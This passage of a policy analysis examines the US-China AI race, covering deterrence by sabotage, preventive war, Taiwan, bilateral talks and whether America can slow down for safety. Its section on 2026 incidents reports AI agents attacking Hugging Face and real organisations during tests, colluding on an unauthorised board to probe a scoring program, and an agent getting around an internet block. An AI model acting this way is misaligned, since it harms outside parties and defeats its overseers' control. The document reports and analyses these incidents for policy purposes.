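| 100 percent | 1.7 years | 32.9 percent |

To reach half within the seven months, the country would have to triple its output. No large economy has sustained growth of even 30 percent a year, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to significantly speed up growth.

Forethought nevertheless describes how a small economic lead could keep growing. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. In a simple version without trade or copying, output after *t* years is

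*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Suppose the follower starts with an output of 1 and *k* is 0.1, so that it grows at a rate of 10 percent a year at first. If the leader starts 15 percent larger, it is 35 percent larger after five years and almost three times as large after eight. The equation can't hold for much longer, because it gives the leader infinite output before the end of the ninth year.

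Trade weakens the argument, because if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a single economy three times the size of America's, which would grow faster. Forethought therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It considers this possible for the United States, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade could be very costly even for the winner. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build EUV chipmaking machines.

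The more serious obstacle is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere, and a country that fell behind in AI could do the same. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would oppose this because it would forbid profitable sales abroad. Forethought acknowledges that its analysis is speculative, and it does not consider that other countries might respond with force.

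RAND researchers expected countries to gain or lose power according to how well they harnessed and managed AI (*AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023). A 2025 RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describes eight possible futures. According to Geopolitic.ro's summary (2025), centralised development of AGI might strengthen the United States and leave others trailing, as in the 1990s, while decentralised development could strengthen its rivals, especially China.

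A centralised project would limit who can use AI, but Ding's history suggests that a country gains most when many firms use a technology and adapt it. The United States would have to spread AI quickly to millions of American workers and to the foreign factories the country relies on, while keeping the technology from China.

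## What would China do before the advantage arrived?

If America's lead in AI kept growing, China would probably respond with more spying, copying and chip-building, and perhaps with sabotage it could deny. An open attack on American data centres or Taiwan is unlikely before the end of 2029, because it would harm China badly and its leaders don't appear to expect transformative AI so soon. They could change their minds quickly if they believed the United States was about to gain lasting dominance.

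### Why a promise would not be enough

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would require China to trust an American promise of non-interference. But once the United States was dominant, nobody could make it keep that promise, and the next president might not want to. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they would have little reason to trust the offer even if the president who made it was sincere. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. It gives a state that is about to fall behind a reason to act while it still can, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI.

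People have proposed such attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had earlier proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

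A simple calculation shows what Chinese leaders would have to believe before they attacked. Let *p* be the chance that the United States becomes dominant if China does nothing, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let *V* be the harm that American dominance would do to China, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*.

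If *p* is 10 percent and *s* is 50 percent, American dominance would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If *p* rises to 80 percent, it would only have to be more than 2.5 times as bad.

A short timetable makes waiting riskier for China. If transformative AI were 20 years away, China could build up its chip industry, protect its nuclear forces and see whether the American lead lasted. If it were two years away, most of this work would finish too late. The two governments would also have little time to build trust by keeping smaller promises. But a very short timetable could make an attack less likely, because China might not notice the danger in time to prepare one.

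An attack is less attractive to Chinese leaders who think their companies are catching up, or that transformative AI is decades away, because they will put *p* close to zero. China's nuclear weapons also reduce *V*, since American dominance would be incomplete as long as China could retaliate.

But leaders could act on mistaken beliefs. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that fear of a disarming American attack could provoke a preventive attack even if the American one were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks a state in that position might feel an "imperative to strike first".

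The contributors disagree about whether a fast race would be more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but American companies would have strong reasons to hide their best models once AI was doing most of their research. Each side would then know as little about the other's abilities as in a slow race, and would have less time to correct mistakes.

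### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when their paper was published. They argue that a major power would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, whether it expected the rival to keep control of the AI or lose it. Knowing this, each side would hold back from making the attempt. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

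They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures.

| Step | What the rival would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how far the project has got | Good security hides progress as well as models |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil training | Engineers may find and repair the damage |
| Open cyberattack | Disable data centres' power or cooling | The victim is likely to retaliate |
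| Physical strike | Destroy data centres | This would be an act of war against a nuclear power |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | Neither side may be able to control the escalation |

Sabotage could help China even if it only delayed American projects. If China could delay every leading American company by seven months without slowing its own, it would erase the present lead. A delay just before AI research sped up would help China even more. In the earlier example of a 25-fold speed-up, each month that the American speed-up was delayed would cut the American lead by 24 months of ordinary progress. But several American companies are close to the frontier, so spoiling one company's training run would leave the others ahead of China.

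MAIM can deter only if each side can see the other's project. Satellites would easily spot the buildings of an American "Manhattan Project" in the desert, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, but they couldn't show whether the chips inside were training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A software intelligence explosion might not require any new buildings. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses often look identical, and inspectors could distinguish them only by seeing secrets that neither country wants to share.

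Spies could give China some of the information it lacks about American AI progress. But American companies need stronger security against theft, and that security would also make it harder for China to tell how close they were to superintelligence. China might then overlook a real threat, or attack because it wrongly believed there was one.

Sabotage also works only if the project stays vulnerable. Mueller lists hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack, and a government that expected sabotage would have strong reason to do both. Destroying a data centre would destroy its chips but not necessarily the model, since the company could keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

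Both sides also need to recognise when a project becomes intolerable. The most natural threshold is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research and development without human help. They think it could lead to a monopoly and that a full-speed attempt would probably end in a loss of control. However, companies are approaching that point gradually, as the rising share of Anthropic's research led by Claude shows. China would have to decide whether a share of 60 percent or 90 percent justified an attack, and would probably have to guess the actual share.

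Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect analogy because a country that starts a forbidden AI project may lose only the project, rather than risk its own destruction as it would by starting a nuclear war. It might reasonably try, especially if it expected the saboteur to fear retaliation. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation work badly against attacks that the victim can't trace, so China would be more likely to use covert sabotage than any other step on the ladder.

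Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM would take work to maintain. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. They think the alternatives are worse. A voluntary halt would fail, they argue, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

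These measures would reduce the risk of a mistake, but some would require a government to leave its most valuable project open to attack. A country trying to win would be unlikely to agree to that. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning that rivals may sabotage one another than as a plan for a stable peace.

### The Manhattan Trap

In their 2024 paper "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race could cause a great-power war. A government usually races because it thinks the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true, its rivals have reason to believe it too, and to do almost anything to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman add that racing would make a loss of control more likely, and that a government with such an advantage could use it against its own democracy.

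Some analysts describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Supporters of racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with arbitrary points. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

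Now suppose that sabotage and the risk of war cost each racer an expected 1.5 points. The American results become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races, ignoring the extra cost | 4 | 2 |
| United States races, counting the extra cost | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With the extra loss included, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the loss were 1.8 points, a likelihood above 20 percent would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they doubt that China is certain to, and think American behaviour affects what China does.

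The argument is strongest against people who expect total victory. Someone who wants a lead only to repair software flaws first or to bargain over chip sales doesn't have to believe that the lead would threaten China's survival, and Beijing doesn't have to believe it either. But American officials who promise "global dominance" in AI make such limited aims hard to believe.

### Taiwan

China could try to slow American AI by cutting off TSMC's chips from Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. The essay offers no evidence that Beijing has considered this, but losing Taiwanese chips would seriously damage the American lead.

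The compute formula gives a rough idea of how much a war could slow AI progress. If a war stopped the growth in training compute but algorithms still became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 13-fold. Progress that previously took a year would then take about 28 months. The slowdown would be smaller at first, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training.

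If transformative AI were only months away, a blockade of Taiwan would do little to stop a model in training, because it can't remove chips that American companies have already installed. To have much effect, China would need to act a year or more in advance, when the evidence that transformative AI was coming would be weaker.

China would also lose chips. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A war would probably cut off both, and Huawei couldn't replace them quickly. But since November, American rules have threatened much of that supply even without a war. As Washington keeps more Taiwanese-made chips from China, Chinese AI companies have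 less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop.

The other risks to China of attacking Taiwan would be far larger. An invasion would require its untested armed forces to cross a defended strait, perhaps while fighting the United States, with some risk of nuclear war. A blockade would be easier to start and stop, but it would still endanger China's trade and give American forces time to respond. Failure could also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Fear of American AI seems unlikely to cause a war by itself, though it could contribute to one if Beijing was already close to attacking for other reasons.

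### An American rehearsal

RAND has tested how officials might react if both countries seemed close to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, American intelligence first reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

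Participants had trouble judging whether either claim was credible. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some discussed giving the companies classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

Participants' answers to that question shaped their advice. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those most afraid of falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

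Everyone in the exercise played an American official, so it is only indirect evidence about China. Still, Chinese officials would face much the same uncertainty about American companies, probably with less information. If experienced people disagree this much about the same intelligence report, China's response to a real one would be very hard to predict.

### What Beijing seems to expect

Judging by its behaviour, China doesn't seem to expect a decisive contest by 2029. The best evidence is its refusal to let in Nvidia's H200 chips despite the shortage at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had still ordered few of them, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China thought the next three years would settle the balance of power, it would probably accept every good chip it could get. Refusing them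 makes more sense if it wants to be independent of American suppliers in the 2030s.

Other policies fit the same view. Beijing's AI Plus strategy sets targets for AI adoption up to 2030. The government hasn't pooled the country's chips, and it lets companies publish the weights of some of their best models. The Cairo Review's essay, strongly critical of American policy, says Chinese officials know the American argument that the first country to reach AGI wins but probably haven't thought through what it implies. It also describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies with few or no military links. The armed forces have used DeepSeek's models, but buying a commercial model is very different from running a secret project to build a decisive weapon.

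President Xi's speeches are weaker evidence, because a leader with a secret crash programme might also call for cooperation. In July Xi called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and said it shouldn't be one country's solo performance, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Xi also has political reasons to avoid a crisis soon. He is preparing for a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington until then. China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rules broke the two presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of export limits on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. A researcher at the ministry said China was being patient but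 still had "many options".

China could still change course suddenly. Outsiders know little about what Chinese intelligence agencies tell Xi, and a clear demonstration of automated AI research in America could persuade him that time was short.

### What the talks have produced

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round, and the next was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

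The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in at a sensitive Chinese or American site wasn't deliberate. If both governments expected sabotage, either could mistake such an accident for the start of it.

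The channel isn't ready for that job. It isn't clear from public statements who would answer an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also may not learn of an incident in time. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. The main US testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI safety work among several agencies and has no central body for it.

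When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed human control of military AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that AI should remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers many more decisions, but it is still only a statement of principle.

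The two armed forces also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the presidents later agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These contacts could make an accidental conflict less likely, but they do little to solve the commitment problem. The United States could keep humans in charge of every weapon and still use better AI to dominate China. To reassure Beijing, Washington would have to accept limits on its most advanced AI and let China verify them. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, but considers an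 AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

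## Can the United States slow down for safety without losing the lead?

The United States could probably slow its AI companies by a few months and stay ahead of China. It might be able to slow them by about a year if Chinese companies also slowed down because they had less to copy. Estimates of how much time safety work needs range from a year or two to many years.

The oldest objection to racing is that a lead in systems nobody can control is a liability. The leading country runs each new kind of system first, so it can't learn from anyone else's accidents. American companies had several accidents with their AI systems in 2026.

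### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of how well they could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

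At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites and hacked into the Australian government data portal.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access, and the company paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. It then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

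The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. The period is about as long as the American lead, so if he is right, the United States would face the danger before China had a comparable model.

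Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes such failures more likely by leaving less time for caution. They add that a country could lose control long after it built its first AGI, so keeping control of the first one would not end the danger. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI would also slow safety research.

Amodei thinks this was a good reply in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their safety then to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers already have plenty to work on. An extra month is probably more useful to them now than it was in 2023, though nobody has measured how much more.

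### A lead as time to spend

If China keeps to its own pace whatever the United States does, the United States can't delay its AI by more than its lead without falling behind. If American companies stopped altogether, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If they worked at half speed, it would last 14 months, but by then they would still be only seven months behind their original schedule.

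*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the choice between speed and caution mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

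Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its caution is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That would earn it just under *s* − Δ points, where *s* is the leader's caution. Accepting defeat would earn it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader can exercise a caution of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Between bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a caution of 0.5 and leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the caution that the leader can exercise.

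In the model, surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the two enemy teams' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a caution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67 percent. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much caution it must give up to win, whereas without that information it might give up caution for nothing.

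This is a weak argument for keeping the lead secret. Each team in the model chooses only once, and teams can't make agreements or check each other's precautions. Learning that a rival is being careful could make a race safer, even if learning that it is close behind makes the race more dangerous. But the model does support the idea that a team gives up less by being careful when it has a larger lead or a less hostile relationship with its rivals.

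Governments' beliefs about the size of the lead may matter as much as its actual size. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. If policymakers never consider the lead large enough, the country will never slow down for safety.

### Amodei's plan and Washington's answer

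Amodei made his proposal in September 2026 because of the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier and because AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry. He wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have.

Under the plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some coordination could be legally difficult. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

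He accepts that democracies acting alone can't slow down by more than their lead. The year or two he wants for safety is longer than the measured lead of six or seven months, so his plan depends on increasing the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic hopes such measures will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would match the time he wants.

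Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Other Republicans gave similar reasons. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media article that relays Reuters reports, says House Speaker Mike Johnson thought a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they build but also thought staying ahead was important. Late in September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that called for internal controls and outside auditors but didn't require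 anyone to slow down.

Chinese commentators saw the plan as a way to hold China back. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, told a Chinese state newspaper that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. The difficulty he described is real, since an American company that slows down alone may lose customers to another American company long before China catches up.

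Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would bind all the companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

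### What Chinese AI would do if American AI slowed

In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down if American companies did, because much of China's speed comes from following the United States. People who oppose slowing down usually assume that China would instead continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

One would limit what companies can use to build AI, for instance by capping their compute or restricting automated AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it. Since each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, a company can give up a lot of compute and lose relatively little ground. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, halving it costs

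12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 = 3.2 months.

At fivefold growth the cost is about five months. In the 13-fold case, a seven-month lead would fall to just under four.

This loss happens only once if the company's effective compute keeps growing at the old rate. But researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If halving their compute made algorithms improve a quarter more slowly, American companies would lose another 1.3 months of their lead every year. Limiting the growth of effective compute would reduce the lead much more. If it grew only 3.6-fold a year instead of 13-fold, progress would run at half speed and the lead would shrink by six months a year.

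Restricting automated research would do little harm to the American lead at first but could later erase it. By the crude calculation used earlier, letting AI lead 26 percent of the research makes it about 1.35 times as fast, so a company that gave this up would lose about three months of progress a year. But if Chinese companies later automated nearly all their research and sped up threefold while American companies kept to the ordinary pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in three and a half months. The United States could safely keep such a limit only while China was far from automating its own research, or if China accepted the same limit.

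In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but must test each new model for longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have only older American models to copy. If copying gains China about six months and American companies delay their releases by another six months, the true gap between the two countries may hardly change, or may even grow.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the difference in chips would by itself put China 13 months behind, and that distillation halves this lag. In a simple version of the argument, all of this copying depends on released models, so each extra month of delay before release adds a month to China's true lag, until it reaches 13 months.

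| Extra delay before release | China's true lag | Lag behind released American models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |

After six and a half months, further delay adds nothing to the true lead, and Chinese models start to catch up with the American models that customers can buy. The benefit is probably smaller than the table shows, because secrets can be stolen and researchers can exchange ideas without a public release. American companies would also earn less, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

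Delaying releases would protect the public against criminals who misuse a new model, but it would do much less about loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a later release date would not have prevented it. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. ChinaTalk itself doesn't count delayed releases as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before, and suggests combining them with limits on compute or research.

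### Reasons for doubt

The argument depends on how much Chinese companies copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States. An American slowdown would not reduce the homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, researchers and data. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to design changes and denies that distillation was responsible, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. If that were true of most Chinese models, China would keep nearly all its speed. Even a more modest estimate, that distillation saves Chinese companies three or four months, would roughly halve the most that delayed releases could add to the lead.

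The benefits of different policies also overlap. If American companies succeeded in blocking distillation, China's lag would grow, but holding back releases would then add little to that lag, so the two measures can't each add six months.

Delays would still be useful even if some people got around the blocks, and there are signs that they will. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of whom sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives limited protection, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructed reasoning.

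Chip controls might give the United States more time. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November rule on rented chips would add about six months to the US lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, which is uncertain. Rented clusters provide about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. By the formula, losing that third would set China back by only about two months, so most of the six-month gain would presumably have to come from preventing Chinese companies from renting more overseas chips later.

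The United States may lose less of its lead by slowing down in the next year than by slowing down later. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* predicts that the controls will be especially painful for China during that year, and Tencent's president has admitted that they will slow the training of the company's models. But Chinese companies may find replacements in Japan or Kazakhstan, and large numbers of H200 chips are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Analysts quoted by Lin think Huawei's systems could make up part of the shortage by 2027.

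China's other strengths would matter less if the slowdown lasted only months. Qian doubts that progress at the frontier would change in that time even if more Chinese researchers began to return from the United States.

A slowdown at home would be hard to enforce. A waiting period limits how a company uses a model internally, so an inspector would have to find out which model had written the code or designed the experiments for the next one. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a company that wanted to mislead the government could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law. If American companies can't verify one another's restraint, each has a reason to cheat, even without pressure from China.

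### How much time would be enough?

Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of the lead. If testing took 1 percent of a company's compute, the lead would shrink by about a day and a half, according to the formula. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points to an American advantage in compute of about ten to one, which far outweighs losses of this size. Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often help innovation. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, though, so it is little evidence about a law meant to slow progress.

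Amodei's waiting period would cause a longer delay, but still one shorter than the present lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The forecasters describe both figures as highly uncertain.

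Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that continuing it throughout the acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

| Measure or estimate | Time |
|---|---|
| Delay from a 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks |
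| Delay from a 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months |
| Measured American lead | 6 to 7 months |
| Lead if China couldn't follow the United States, by ChinaTalk's estimate | 13 to 14 months |
| Extra time Amodei wants | 12 to 24 months |
| Slowdown needed to make the risk very small, according to Lifland | Many years |

The US lead is long enough for the waiting periods but not for the extra time Amodei wants. Even a 13-month lead would cover only the lower end of his range, and the United States would have to use almost all of it. The country would then reach transformative AI at about the same time as China, without a head start in hacking, defence or bargaining. That would be worthwhile to someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI, but someone who fears Chinese power more would want to keep several months of the lead.

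Zvi thinks the United States can be more cautious than Amodei believes. He argues that a Chinese company that caught up would not necessarily push the frontier much further, since following is easier than leading. If he is right, using up the lead would be less dangerous than it sounds, because American companies could speed up again once China drew level. Waiting that long would be risky if China had automated its research by then.

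The largest disagreement is over how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small if they take enough care. Lifland and his colleagues don't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligence safe, even with AI helping on the research. Both are judgements, because nobody has solved the problem yet.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Talks between the two countries have so far produced no limits on either's most advanced AI. But if safety needs many years, even the longest lead Anthropic hopes for would be too short, and the United States could get the time only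 by agreement with China.

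## Is the lead worth more if transformative AI comes soon or late?

A month of lead is probably worth most to the United States if transformative AI arrives by 2029. China will still be short of chips then and will have had little time to prepare. But the United States will also have had little time to learn to use the technology, protect it from theft and keep it under control. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, the United States could be much better prepared but have lost its lead.

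### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic makes the fullest case that the next few years matter most. It expects transformative AI by 2028, and its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for that year, which depend mostly on what the US government does about chips and copying.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the US government has closed the loopholes in its export controls and funded proper enforcement. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model that is as big an advance as Claude Mythos Preview was in 2026, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their software and agree on rules for AI. More countries buy American AI and join the American coalition, which helps extend the lead. Beijing also has more reason to cooperate on safety and trade.

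In the other scenario, Chinese companies keep using smuggled and rented chips and distilling American models. Their models are slightly weaker, but China makes up for that by adopting AI faster. Its military hackers break into more of the critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap computing from data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries.

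In this second scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, roughly as they do now. Anthropic thinks democracies would then get no security advantage from having built the technology first. It therefore thinks a lead as short as today's would not be enough in 2028, and that the United States needs a lead two to four times as long.

To get such a lead, Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, the renting of foreign data centres and the sale of chipmaking equipment through gaps in the rules. It wants Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal and to let American companies share information about them with one another and the government. It also wants the government to keep promoting American AI abroad. The November rule on rented chips has since met part of the first request.

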